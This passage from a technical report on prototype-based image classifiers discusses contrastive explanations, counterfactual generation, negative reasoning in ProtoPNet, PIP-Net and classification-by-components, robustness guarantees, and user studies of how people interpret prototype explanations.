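Miller also describes a distinction by the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber that matters for prototypes. A P-contrast is the question of why one object has one property rather than another, such as why the input at 8.4 is an A rather than a B. An O-contrast is the question of why two objects differ, such as why the input at 8.4 is an A while the case at 6 is a B. Someone who doubts a prediction usually has a P-contrast in mind, but a display that puts a B prototype beside the input addresses an O-contrast. The answers can differ. The input is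 2.4 away from the prototype at 6, but it would only have to move a little more than 0.9 for the rule to classify it as B.

### How close the foil came

One number can show how clearly the fact beat the foil. Let d⁺ be the distance to the nearest prototype of the predicted class and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of the foil class. The relative distance is

$$\mu(x) = \frac{d^+ - d^-}{d^+ + d^-}$$

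For the input at 8.4 the ratio is (0.6 − 2.4)/(0.6 + 2.4) = −0.6, and for the input at 7.6 it is −0.07. A value of −1 means the input coincides with a prototype of the predicted class, and 0 means it lies on the boundary between the two classes. Generalized LVQ trains its prototypes with a loss function based on this ratio, usually with squared distances.

Two inputs with the same ratio can be at different distances from the boundary. An input at 10 is 1 from the prototype at 9 and 4 from the one at 6, so its relative distance is −0.6, the same as for the input at 8.4. But the input at 10 would have to move 2.5 to reach the boundary, while the input at 8.4 would have to move only 0.9. Showing the distances to both prototypes along with the ratio therefore helps.

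Under the nearest-prototype rule, these two distances fully explain why A beat B. If a network adds up evidence from many prototypes, the explanation has to include more scores. In the toy image used earlier to illustrate ProtoPNet, B won by 4.61 to 1.48. A's total came from two prototypes and B's from one, so explaining B's lead of 3.13 requires all three scores.

### Four contrasting examples

People may also want an example to compare with the input. The table shows four ways to choose one for the input at 8.4, which the rule assigns to A.

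| Contrasting example | Choice | Class | Distance from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest prototype of the foil class | 6 | B | 2.4 |
| Least similar prototype | 1 | A | 7.4 |
| Near miss | 7 | B | 1.4 |
| Generated counterfactual | Just below 7.5 | B | Just over 0.9 |

**The nearest prototype of the foil class** is a typical example of that class. It stays the same from one input to the next, so a person can learn what it looks like. But a method that picks typical cases tends to pick them well inside their class, so this prototype may differ from the input in ways that don't matter to the decision.

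The least similar prototype belongs to A, the predicted class, so it gives no contrast. B's prototype lies between the two A prototypes, so it is never the farthest of the three, whether the input is at 8.4 or elsewhere. A method that looks for a useful contrast therefore has to check a prototype's class as well as its similarity to the input.

The prototype at 1 does show how varied class A is. In that respect it resembles a semi-factual, which Poché and colleagues define as the case farthest from the input that gets the same prediction. Among the seven training cases, that is the one at 0, and the explanation would be "even if the value were 0, the prediction would still be A". This is true, but it omits that the rule predicts B for everything between 3.5 and 7.5. At least one method therefore searches for semi-factuals only between the input and the nearest case from another class.

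A **near miss** is an example from another class that has nearly the same structure as the input. The term comes from Patrick Winston's work in the 1970s on programs that learned to describe arrangements of blocks. Two upright blocks with a third across the top form an arch, but if the uprights touch, the arrangement is a near miss.

The seven points have only one feature and so hardly any structure. The table therefore uses the point 7, which is the input's counterfactual among the real cases. Researchers also call such a case the nearest unlike neighbour. In data with many features, this neighbour may not be a near miss in Winston's sense, because two cases can be close together and still differ slightly in every feature.

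**A generated counterfactual** is an artificial case instead of a real one. For models that use the nearest-prototype rule, a short calculation can replace the usual search. Kaden, Reuss and Villmann (2026), in *Geometric-analytical Generation of Counterfactuals for Prototype-based Classifiers*, offer three versions:

1. Move the input by the shortest route to the boundary between its nearest prototype and the foil's nearest prototype.
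2. Move the input straight towards the foil's prototype until it reaches that boundary.
3. Ignore the input's exact position and take the midpoint between the two prototypes.

All three give 7.5 for the input at 8.4, but they can differ when there is a second feature. If the input is at (8.4, 1) and the prototypes are at (9, 0) and (6, 0), the results are (7.5, 1), (7.5, 0.63) and (7.5, 0). Kaden and colleagues found that the three versions also produced noticeably different images of handwritten digits. They leave the choice to the user and suggest the midpoint when the input's measurements are noisy.

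These points lie exactly on the boundary, so a case has to move slightly past them for the prediction to change. One also has to check the new prediction, because it may be a third class. If a class C had a prototype at 7.4, the rule would assign a case at 7.5 to C, even though the intended class was B.

Poché and colleagues repeat a warning that good counterfactuals are hard to find among real cases, because the data are often too sparse to contain one that is close to the input and differs in only a few features. A generated case can be made as close to the input as needed, but it may not look realistic.

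### Steering a counterfactual towards a prototype

Prototypes can help make generated counterfactuals more plausible. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, give the example of a model that values a house at less than £500,000. Adding only bedrooms might raise the valuation above that threshold, but the house would still have the floor area of a cheaper one, so it wouldn't resemble the houses that are actually worth more. They want a counterfactual to lie close to the data of the foil class, not just to the data as a whole.

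Their method starts with the input x₀ and looks for a change δ that minimises

$$L = c \, L_{\text{pred}} + \beta \lVert \delta \rVert_1 + \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + L_{\text{AE}} + L_{\text{proto}}$$

The prediction term, L_pred, falls as the probability of the original class drops below that of the strongest alternative. The next two terms keep the change small and confined to few features. L_AE, which is optional, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a case and then tries to reconstruct it. If the autoencoder reconstructs the changed case badly, the case probably doesn't resemble the training data. The last term pulls the changed case towards a prototype:

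$$L_{\text{proto}} = \theta \, \lVert \text{ENC}(x_0 + \delta) - \text{proto}_j \rVert_2^2, \qquad \text{proto}_i = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{ENC}(x_k^i)$$

ENC is the half of the autoencoder that compresses a case into an embedding. For each class i other than the predicted one, the method averages the embeddings of the K cases closest to the input among those the model assigns to i. The class whose average is closest to the input becomes the foil, j. The software's documentation, Seldon's *Counterfactuals guided by prototypes on MNIST*, suggests that for an image of a 7, the closest class might be 9.

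Unlike most others in this report, these prototypes depend on the input. They also guide the search without appearing in the explanation, which shows only the counterfactual. Without an encoder, the method works with the original features, and each prototype is a real case, the k-th nearest to the input in its class.

On the line, if K is 3, the prototype for the input at 8.4 is 6, the average of 5, 6 and 7. If the loss includes only the squared size of the change and the prototype term, it is lowest at 7.2 when θ is 1. The search crosses the boundary at 7.5 on the way to 7.2 and finds a counterfactual. When θ is 0.5, the loss is lowest at 7.6, which is still an A, so the pull towards the prototype is too weak. The method returns the smallest change it tries that alters the prediction. With one feature, the prototype therefore affects only whether the search reaches the boundary, but with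 many features it also affects where the search crosses it.

Van Looveren and Klaise tested several versions of the loss on images of handwritten digits, generating 1,500 counterfactuals with each. They measured plausibility with two autoencoders, one trained only on the foil class and one only on the original class. The score is the first autoencoder's reconstruction error divided by the second's, so a score below 1 means the counterfactual fits the foil class better.

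| Terms in the loss, besides the size of the change | Seconds per counterfactual | Search steps | Plausibility score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 13.06 | 5,158 | 1.56 |
| Prediction and autoencoder | 8.40 | 2,380 | 1.36 |
| Prediction and prototype | 3.06 | 835 | 1.16 |
| Prototype only | 1.93 | 777 | 1.10 |

The prototype improved both speed and plausibility more than the autoencoder did. It also made the prediction term unnecessary, because a case that moves towards another class's prototype usually changes class on the way. If one can query a model but not see inside it, each search step on a 28 by 28 image takes 1,568 queries with the prediction term, to estimate how the prediction responds to each pixel. Without the term, one query per step is enough to check whether the prediction has changed.

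Even the best average score on the digits was above 1, which suggests that a typical counterfactual still fitted its original class slightly better than the foil. The results were better on 30 measurements of cell nuclei from breast tumours, where the prototype term lowered the score from 2.07 to 0.94. The term also made the changes larger or less sparse. Van Looveren and Klaise argue that this can make sense, because if a tumour's largest nuclei grow, the average size should usually rise too.

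They call their counterfactuals interpretable because they lie close to the foil class's data. They didn't test whether people understand them better.

### Choosing a contrasting image by its concepts

Kaidashova, Finzel and Schmid (2025), in *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification*, keep to real images and list the differences between them. They trained a standard image network to tell teapots from vases, two classes that look fairly alike. Their method works as follows:

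1. Compute the embeddings of all the test images that the network classifies correctly.
2. For the image to explain, such as a teapot, find the vase whose embedding is most similar by cosine similarity.
3. For both images, calculate how much each of 512 neurons in one layer contributed to the prediction, and treat each neuron as a concept.
4. Drop the concepts that both images share, and keep those that appear in only one of them.
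5. Name the remaining concepts, by hand or automatically, and report that the image is a teapot and not a vase because it contains some of them and lacks the others.

The second step applies Lipton's condition, because the most similar vase should share much of the teapot's background. The third step connects the comparison to the model, because the concepts come from what the network responded to rather than from what a person notices in the two photographs.

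Kaidashova and colleagues then tested whether more relevant concepts give shorter explanations. They sorted the concepts by relevance and divided them into four groups, each with a quarter of the total relevance. The median explanation contained about 17 concepts from the most relevant group, 40 from the second, 78 from the third, and about 100 from the least relevant. They conclude that highly relevant concepts distinguish the classes better, so an explanation needs fewer of them.

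But the groups would produce this pattern even if relevant concepts were no better at distinguishing the classes. Suppose one concept contributes 25 per cent of the relevance, two contribute 12.5 per cent each, five contribute 5 per cent each and 25 contribute 1 per cent each. The four groups contain 1, 2, 5 and 25 concepts. Two images with no concepts in common would give explanations of 2, 4, 10 and 50 concepts, because it takes more small contributions to make up a quarter of the total. A better test would compare the share of concepts in each group that differ between the images.

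Seventeen concepts is also a long answer to a question that, by the paper's own account, the word "spout" might settle.

The second test was whether explanations stay the same length when the image changes slightly. Turning the images upside down made no statistically significant difference in the three most relevant groups. A rotation of only 10 degrees did change the length in some groups, though the text and the table give different results for the most relevant one. Random noise changed the length in every group, but explanations became shorter according to the results section and longer according to the discussion. Length is also a weak measure of stability, because an explanation could still have 17 concepts after every one of them had changed. Kaidashova and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine which concepts changed.

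### What a contrasting prototype adds

The main argument for contrasting prototypes is that they fit the question people are asking. According to Miller, people tend to ask for explanations when something surprises them, meaning they expected a different outcome. If they name that outcome, they also reveal which part of the model they don't understand. A contrastive answer can be short because it leaves out whatever the actual and expected outcomes have in common.

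Faithfulness is another reason to include a contrasting prototype when the model uses the nearest-prototype rule. The distance of 0.6 to the prototype at 9 doesn't guarantee that the answer is A, since a B prototype might be closer. Adding that the nearest B prototype is 2.4 away shows that the model chooses A over B.

A display of prototypes from classes A and B should also mark which features separate them from the input, because two examples side by side don't by themselves explain the contrast. Miller makes a similar criticism of systems that answer a contrastive question with two complete explanations and leave the person to find the difference. Karolczak and Stefanowski's alike parts highlight features that mattered to both the input and its prototype. They would need a counterpart that highlights features that mattered and differ.

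### The foil has to be guessed

People often ask "why A?" without saying what they expected instead, and a model that classifies 200 bird species has 199 possible foils for each answer. Van Looveren and Klaise's method picks the closest class as the foil. This is a reasonable default, because people are also likely to confuse similar classes. But if a birdwatcher expected a gull and the network answered "tern", a comparison with another species of tern won't explain why the answer wasn't "gull".

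Interpreting the question as "why A rather than not A?" loses the advantage of a contrast because, as Lipton showed, it amounts to asking for all the causes of A. The simplest solution is to let people name the foil, and Kaden and colleagues' calculation works for any class a person chooses. Where that isn't possible, Miller suggests inferring the foil from what would normally have happened, or even from where the person is looking.

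Some questions may have no foil. Van Bouwel and Weber think that people who ask out of curiosity often just want to know how something came about. A prototype of the predicted class may serve these people better than a contrast.

### A distant example differs in too many ways

A typical vase has no spout, but it may also differ from a particular teapot in colour, size, material and background. A person who sees the two together can't tell which of these differences affected the classification. Such a comparison violates Lipton's condition, which is the strongest reason not to use the least similar prototype, even when it belongs to the foil class.

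Closer examples are less typical of their class and sometimes misleading. For the B at 7, the closest A is the case at 9, which might be a B with the wrong label. Someone who studied that pair to learn how A differs from B could be studying a labelling error. An explanation could include both a near miss, to show where the boundary is, and a prototype, to show what the foil class normally looks like, though this makes the explanation longer.

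### A visible difference may not be one the model used

Even if two images differ only in the spout and the background, the network might have relied on the background. Neither similarity between embeddings nor a careful choice of prototypes rules this out.

Relevance scores, like those Kaidashova and colleagues use, only partly explain why a model chose one class over another. They estimate which concepts contributed to each prediction, but each set of scores concerns the evidence for a single class, such as "teapot" or "vase". Subtracting one set from the other doesn't establish that adding or removing a concept would change the prediction. Testing that requires making the change and running the model again.

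A counterfactual shows that its changes together are enough to alter a model's prediction, but not that each change is necessary. In the conference version of their paper, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021) give the example of a 46-year-old man whom a model predicts to earn at most $50,000 a year. He finished his education at high school and works for a private employer. If he instead had a bachelor's degree and worked for a state government, the model would predict that he earns more than $50,000. Running the model again with only the degree changed, and then with only the employer changed, would show whether either change is enough by itself. If the degree is, the explanation doesn't need to mention his employer.

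## Dissimilarity as evidence inside the model

A display can include a dissimilar prototype that had no effect on the prediction. With prototypes at 1, 6 and 9, the nearest-prototype rule would still assign an input at 8.4 to A if the prototype at 1 were removed. Low similarity matters more in networks like ProtoPNet, which add up scores, because a class gets fewer points when the input matches its prototypes badly. This reduces the support for the class but doesn't count as evidence against it. Some networks also use dissimilarity as evidence in its own right, or count a match against a class, and researchers call both negative reasoning.

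### Two mechanisms with one name

Negative reasoning has no agreed meaning in the literature, as Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*. In ProtoPNet, the presence of a prototype lowers a class's score through a negative weight. In classification-by-components (CBC), a 2019 method, the absence of a prototype can be evidence for a class.

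Suppose a model of the seven points has only one prototype, at 6, and an input at distance d has similarity e^(−d/2) to it. B's score is this similarity. A has no prototype of its own, so its score depends on the mechanism. Under the first mechanism, A's score is the similarity multiplied by a weight of −0.5. Under the second, it is 1 minus the similarity.

| Input | B's score | A's score with a negative weight | A's score when absence counts |
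|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | 0.82 | −0.41 | 0.18 |
| 8.4 | 0.30 | −0.15 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With the negative weight, A never scores higher than B. When the input is far from the prototype, nothing is deducted from A's score and the two tie. If the prototype's absence counts as evidence for A, then A wins at 8.4, and one prototype is enough for all seven points, as it was for the decision tree.

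The two mechanisms differ only by a constant, because "1 minus the similarity" is the same as giving the similarity a weight of −1 and adding 1. ProtoPNet's final layer has no such constants, so a class gains from a prototype's absence only relative to a rival class that loses points.

### ProtoPNet's negative weights

Chen and colleagues start each class's weights in ProtoPNet at 1 for its own prototypes and −0.5 for all others, to shape the prototypes the network learns. If part of a sparrow photograph closely matches a gull prototype, the negative weight lowers the sparrow total and the loss rises. This pushes the network to learn gull prototypes that sparrows don't match.

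These starting weights never change which class wins. Let S_k be the summed scores of class k's own prototypes and T the sum over all prototypes. The total for class k is then

$$S_k - 0.5\,(T - S_k) = 1.5\,S_k - 0.5\,T$$

T is the same for every class, so the order of the classes depends only on S_k. In the earlier toy image with three patches, B scored 4.61 and A scored 1.48. With the negative weights, B scores 3.87 and A scores −0.83, which raises B's probability from about 96 to 99 per cent.

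Negative weights can change the predicted class when they differ between classes. If an image scores 3 on class A's only prototype and 2.5 on class B's, A is ahead. But if A has a weight of −0.4 for B's prototype and B has no negative weight, A's score drops to 2 and the model predicts B.

The last stage of training could produce such differences, because it adjusts each weight separately. It minimises

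$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{CrsEnt}_i + \lambda \sum_{k} \sum_{j:\, p_j \notin P_k} \lvert w_{k,j} \rvert$$

where w_{k,j} is class k's weight for prototype j. The second term is the penalty that shrinks the weights for other classes' prototypes, but it doesn't forbid negative values. Chen and colleagues want these weights near 0 so that the model relies less on concluding that a bird belongs to one species because it doesn't belong to another. Saralajew and colleagues credit them with the stronger claim that negative reasoning isn't intuitive for people. The main text of the ProtoPNet paper calls the small weights "desirable" and cites no evidence about people.

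### NP-ProtoPNet and chest X-rays

*An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for Covid-19 Detection With Chest X-Ray Images* (Singh and Yow, 2021) describes ProtoPNet as having a "zero connection" between a prototype and the wrong classes. Chen and colleagues' theorem about projection assumes this, but a trained ProtoPNet only comes close to it. Singh and Yow's variant, NP-ProtoPNet, deliberately makes these connections negative, so that resemblance to one class remains evidence against the others.

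Gen-ProtoPNet, a successor, also starts with weights of 1 and −0.5 but uses prototypes that cover larger patches. In a worked example, an X-ray of a Covid-19 patient gets totals of 0.75 for Covid, −0.62 for normal and −0.62 for pneumonia. Similarity scores can't be negative, so the negative totals must come from negative weights. If the two wrong classes had totals of 0 instead, the probability of Covid would be 51 per cent rather than 66. The negative weights therefore raised the probability of Covid, but it would have been the most likely class without them.

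Gen-ProtoPNet was up to 87.27 per cent accurate on the three classes, compared with 88.42 per cent for a network without prototypes. Singh and Yow report that its larger prototypes worked better than the small ones in ProtoPNet and NP-ProtoPNet. That comparison concerns prototype size, so it gives little evidence about whether negative weights help.

Singh and Yow had 748 Covid X-rays, added a copy of each to balance the classes, and describe dividing the resulting 1,496 images into training and test sets. Unless they kept both copies of each image in the same set, some of the test images were also used for training.

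### PIP-Net counts only what is present

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, in *PIP-Net*, rule out negative weights altogether. Their network gives each prototype a presence score between 0 and 1, and a class's total is

$$o_k = \sum_{j} p_j \, w_{j,k}, \qquad w_{j,k} \ge 0$$

where p_j is the presence score of prototype j. They compare this to a scoring sheet on which each part found in the image can only add points. An image with none of the relevant parts scores close to 0 for every class, which is why the network can abstain.

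Common ways of normalising a network's scores would lose this property, because they would turn a presence score of 0 into some other number. Nauta and colleagues instead train on log(o² + 1), which stays at 0 when o is 0 and also encourages the network to drop irrelevant prototypes. With one underlying network, PIP-Net used an average of only four prototypes for the predicted bird species.

### Classification-by-components

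CBC calls its prototypes components, because they don't belong to any particular class. In the original version, each class assigns every component three probabilities that add up to 1: that the component should be present (r⁺), that it should be absent (r⁻), and that it is irrelevant. If d_k is the probability that component k is present in the input, the score for class c is

$$p_c(x) = \frac{\sum_k \left( r^{+}_{c,k} \, d_k + r^{-}_{c,k} \, (1 - d_k) \right)}{\sum_k \left( r^{+}_{c,k} + r^{-}_{c,k} \right)}$$

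Saralajew and colleagues found a flaw in this formula. Suppose a class uses one component with r⁺ at 0.9 and r⁻ at 0. When the component is present, the score is 0.9/0.9 = 1. If r⁺ is 0.009, so that the component is almost certainly irrelevant, the score is still 1. The model can therefore assign a class full confidence based on almost no evidence. The flaw also makes the model hard to train. On handwritten digits, the original CBC learned nearly identical reasoning for 4, 5, 8 and 9, so its choice among them was close to random.

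Their successor drops the "irrelevant" option and gives each class its own weights for the components:

$$p_c(x) = \sum_k \left( r_{c,k} \, d_k(x) + (1 - r_{c,k})(1 - d_k(x)) \right) b_{c,k}, \qquad d_k(x) = \exp\left( -\frac{\lVert x - w_k \rVert}{\sigma_k} \right)$$

Here r_{c,k} is the probability that class c requires component k to be present, and 1 − r_{c,k} is the probability that the class requires it to be absent. The weights b_{c,k} add up to 1 for each class, and a component with weight 0 has no effect on that class. The component's position is w_k, and σ_k sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For example, the version of the seven-point model in which absence counts has one component, at 6, which B requires to be present and A requires to be absent.

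One can rewrite the score as a weighted sum plus a constant:

$$p_c(x) = \sum_k (2 r_{c,k} - 1) \, b_{c,k} \, d_k(x) + \beta_c, \qquad \beta_c = \sum_k (1 - r_{c,k}) \, b_{c,k}$$

The constant β_c is the share of a class's evidence that comes from absence. Without it, the formula would describe a radial basis function (RBF) network, a classifier that adds up weighted similarities to learned points.

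When Saralajew and colleagues trained a version of CBC on patches of handwritten digits, it learned two ways to recognise a 7. For the American 7, it required a corner at the upper right and the absence of two round shapes, which would help to rule out a 9. Its evidence for the European 7 included the bar across the middle.

### Two species that differ by a crest

Saralajew and colleagues defend using a feature's absence as evidence with a thought experiment about two classes that differ in one feature. Suppose species A and B have the same beak, wing and tail, but only A has a crest. The table gives the scores for A and B, in that order, under five rules. The last column is for an image with none of the four parts.

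| Rule | Crest present | Crest missing | No known part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive weights, all 1 | 4, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Positive weights, 1 for A and 1.2 for B | 4, 3.6 | 3, 3.6 | 0, 0 |
| As in the first row, but B has a weight of −1 for the crest | 4, 2 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Positive weights that add up to 1 for each class | 1, 1 | 0.75, 1 | 0, 0 |
| CBC, equal weights | 1, 0.75 | 0.75, 1 | 0, 0.25 |

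The first rule identifies A but gives no decision when the crest is missing. Giving B a negative weight for the crest doesn't help, because nothing is deducted if there is no crest. CBC classifies both birds correctly, by the same margin.

The second rule also classifies both species correctly, so a model like PIP-Net can separate them without negative reasoning, by giving B larger weights for the parts they share. But its explanation for B would then show a beak, a wing and a tail, all of which A also has. It would leave out the missing crest, which determined the result, since the model would have chosen A if the crest had been present.

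PIP-Net's weights vary a lot between species. Saralajew and colleagues report an average weight of 14.1 for the blue jay and 8.7 for the green jay. They object that large weights can let a weak match outweigh a strong one, and show a fish crow that PIP-Net misclassified as a raven for this reason.

### How much of the accuracy comes from absence

To test CBC on photographs, Saralajew and colleagues replaced PIP-Net's final layer with their own and kept the same underlying network. They also trained a version that could use only the presence of prototypes as evidence.

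| Model | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 84.3% | 88.2% | 92.0% |
| CBC | 87.8% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| CBC, presence only | 28.6% | 25.3% | 69.5% |

They conclude that negative reasoning explains the gain in accuracy. The collapse in the last row suggests only that a model with restricted weights needs evidence from absence. That row tests a version of PIP-Net whose weights have to add up to 1 for each class. The fourth rule in the crest table has the same restriction, and it gives B a perfect score even when the crest is present. PIP-Net itself, without the restriction, also uses only presence and scores 84.3 per cent on birds.

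They also observed that CBC rarely used negative reasoning with ResNet-50 as the underlying network, yet it still beat PIP-Net on that network by 1.3 points on birds and 6.2 on cars. Something other than negative reasoning, perhaps the different loss function, must therefore account for part of the improvement.

The pattern was similar for small models, each with 20 components or prototypes, that classified handwritten digits without an underlying neural network. The table also shows the share of test images that the models still classified correctly after an attack that could change each image by a distance of up to 1, and the share for which a theorem guarantees the correct answer under any such change.

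| Model | Accuracy | After the attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF network, free weights | 92.2% | 61.9% | – |
| RBF network, weights add up to 1 | 77.3% | 57.7% | 0.7% |
| Generalized LVQ | 80.5% | 59.6% | 32.3% |
| Original CBC | 81.8% | 62.0% | – |
| CBC | 87.4% | 68.1% | 0.2% |
| CBC trained for robustness | 87.8% | 62.8% | 15.2% |

CBC was 10 points more accurate than the restricted RBF network and 5 points less accurate than the free one. Saralajew and colleagues accept the 5-point loss to get weights that people can interpret as probabilities.

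### What the robustness theorem guarantees

For an input that CBC correctly assigns to class y, the theorem gives a distance that the input can move without changing the prediction:

$$\sigma_{\min} \, \min_{c' \ne y} \, \ln \frac{V + \sqrt{V^2 + 4UW}}{2U}, \qquad V = \beta_y - \beta_{c'}$$

$$U = \sum_k \left[ (1 - r_{y,k}) \, b_{y,k} + r_{c',k} \, b_{c',k} \right] d_k, \qquad W = \sum_k \left[ r_{y,k} \, b_{y,k} + (1 - r_{c',k}) \, b_{c',k} \right] d_k$$

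U is the sum of the detected components that favour the rival class c′, and W is the sum of those that favour y. V is the advantage y gets from its constant, and σ_min is the smallest σ_k. In the one-component model, an input at 8.4 has U = 0.60, V = 1 and W = 0, which gives a safe distance of 1.01. The bound is exact here because the model switches to B at 7.39.

The bound can be very loose when there are many components. CBC still classified 68.1 per cent of the digits correctly after the attack, but the theorem guaranteed this for only 0.2 per cent. These models used squared distances, which require a weaker version of the theorem. With ordinary distances, CBC trained for robustness had a guarantee for 35.0 per cent of the images and an accuracy of 83.7 per cent, compared with 32.4 and 79.5 per cent for generalized LVQ.

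The theorem applies to the exponential similarity in the formula above, so it doesn't cover the CBC that did so well on birds. Saralajew and colleagues couldn't reliably train the exponential version on top of a deep network, so they used PIP-Net's similarity instead. Even if they had trained it, the guarantee would apply only to changes in the embedding, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' attack on ProtoPNet changed pixels.

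### Should absence count?

Nauta and colleagues want a model that people find intuitive, and a list of parts found in the image is easy to check. Absent parts are harder to present, because any photograph lacks almost all possible parts. Explanations by elimination can also leave out what the class looks like, as the decision tree for the seven points did with class A. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (Narayanan and Bergen, 2024) compares ProtoTree's reasoning to a series of yes-or-no questions. If every answer on the path to a species is "no", the explanation names only parts that the bird doesn't have.

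A model may also use the absence of something irrelevant to the object. When CBC recognised a cardinal, part of its evidence was that the photograph showed no water. This works for a collection in which cardinals rarely appear near the coast, but the absence of water isn't a feature of the bird.

Saralajew and colleagues reply that people do reason from absence, and cite cognitive science research on when they treat missing evidence as informative. In one of their examples, which seems natural enough, CBC distinguished a vermilion flycatcher from a cardinal partly because the bird lacked the cardinal's broad beak. Someone would want to know this if they asked why the bird wasn't a cardinal.

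Some classes are also hard to describe except by what they lack. Nauta and colleagues use an invented task in which one class contains pictures with a sun or a dog, and the other contains pictures with neither. They use it to discuss prototypes that mix two objects, but it also shows a problem with their own rule. If the only prototypes are a sun and a dog, the second class can never score above 0. PIP-Net could avoid this by giving that class a small weight for something in every picture, such as grass, but the explanation would then be "because there is grass", which is true of every picture in both classes.

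In the crest example, I think the case for showing absence is strongest when the model makes a mistake. Suppose a leaf hides the crest of a bird of species A, and CBC and the rule with larger weights for B both classify the bird as B. CBC's explanation would include "no crest", so a person could look for the crest and notice the leaf. The other explanation would show a beak, a wing and a tail that are all in the photograph, so nothing would look wrong.

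Inputs from no known class are a reason not to count absence as evidence. When Nauta and colleagues set PIP-Net's thresholds so that it accepted 95 per cent of pet photographs, it wrongly accepted 12.9 per cent of bird photographs and 0.9 per cent of car photographs. A CBC that detects none of its components gives each class its constant β_c, so the class that relies most on absence gets the highest score. In the crest example that is B, with a score of 0.25. A threshold could still reject the image, because a real B scores 1. But in the one-component model of the seven points, A relies on absence alone, and an input at 30 gets the highest possible score for A. No threshold can separate members of such a class from unknown inputs that also lack the component.

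## What tests with people show

Researchers have to test people to find out whether an explanation such as "no crest" makes them check the photograph or just trust the model. Their tests measure how well people sort new cases with the help of prototypes, how fast they are, how well they predict a model's output, whether they notice its mistakes, and which explanations they like.

### Sorting photographs with prototypes and criticisms

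Kim, Khanna and Koyejo ran a pilot study of MMD-critic. Each question showed six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and a new photograph that belonged to one of them. Participants had to pick the right group as quickly and accurately as they could. Guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time.

| What people saw of each group | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
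| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Randomly chosen images | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |

The first three displays contained the same number of images, so the criticisms replaced some of the prototypes. People did better with criticisms even though they saw fewer prototypes.

But the pilot does little more than justify a larger study. Only four people took part, and each answered 18 questions after three practice ones. That makes about 18 answers per display, so the difference between 87.5 and 75 per cent is roughly two answers. Jitkrittum lists the small number of participants among his open questions about the paper. The pilot also had no display that combined prototypes with random images, so it can't show whether MMD-critic's choice of criticisms mattered.

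The fastest display wasn't the most accurate one. People took about 20 seconds longer per question with criticisms than with prototypes alone.

Participants had to name the true group of each animal, not a model's prediction. The pilot therefore tested prototypes as a summary of data and provides little evidence about whether they help people understand a model.

### Predicting a model's output

Tan and colleagues asked people online to predict whether an ensemble of decision trees would classify cars as fuel-efficient. Participants saw either prototypes or Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features, and then predicted the model's answer for 13 cars. Two of the cars were attention checks, and 42 people remained after the researchers excluded everyone who failed a check.

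People who saw prototypes predicted the model's output correctly 79 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for those who saw Shapley values. The difference is less than one car per person. The p-value is about 0.035 in a one-sided test, which checks only for an advantage of prototypes, but would be about 0.07 in a two-sided test, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The two groups were almost equally confident, at 2.78 and 2.74 on a scale of 1 to 4.

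The study had no group without an explanation, so one can't tell how much of the 79 per cent was due to the prototypes. One participant who saw them concluded that the model treats cars with small engines as efficient, which many people would have guessed anyway.

In a harder test, people see a case, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered version of the case. Hase and Bansal ran such tests with a prototype model for text and tables. Nauta and Seifert (2023) report in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* that prototypes were effective in these tests. These prototypes were whole cases, so the result may not carry over to prototypes that are patches of photographs.

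### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

People who can predict a model's output may still be unable to tell when it is wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could tell when ProtoPNet and ProtoTree were wrong. It also tested GradCAM and BagNet, which colour the image regions that counted towards a prediction. Each study had 50 online participants. The researchers used photographs of birds and hid the species names so that participants would have to rely on the explanations.

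In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct one. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

| Method | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Correct species picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
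| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

People accepted the model's mistakes least often with ProtoPNet, but they still accepted more than half of them. Suppose a model is right 80 times out of 100, and a person accepts or rejects its predictions at the rates in the table. With ProtoPNet's explanations, the person would accept about 59 right predictions and 11 wrong ones. The accepted predictions would be right about 85 per cent of the time instead of 80, but the person would reject 21 right predictions to catch 9 mistakes. With ProtoTree, the accepted predictions would be right only about 81 per cent of the time.

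Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute the high acceptance rates to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. Their data don't quite establish this, because nobody judged predictions without explanations. The species names were hidden, so a group without explanations would have had no basis for judging, and the researchers compared the results with chance instead. People who know little about birds may tend to believe a computer with or without an explanation.

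The last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly. For photographs it misclassified, the figure fell to 26.4 per cent for GradCAM and 32.0 per cent for BagNet. The researchers didn't run this version with the two prototype networks, so the evidence that people miss those networks' mistakes comes only from the first task.

The researchers also simplified both networks' explanations. An image can pass through up to ten decisions in ProtoTree, which overwhelmed people in early trials. In the four-way task, participants therefore saw the model's earlier decisions and made only the last two, by judging whether each prototype was present in the photograph. They correctly answered 86.5 per cent of separate questions about a simple decision tree, so the difficulty probably lay in judging the matches rather than in following the tree.

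Prototypes also took longer to use. The average session lasted 13.6 minutes for ProtoPNet and 10.4 for ProtoTree, but less than 7 for either of the other methods. Participants may have spent part of the extra time rating how similar each prototype was to its match, which the other methods didn't require.

### Why the same network scored 54.5 and 96 per cent

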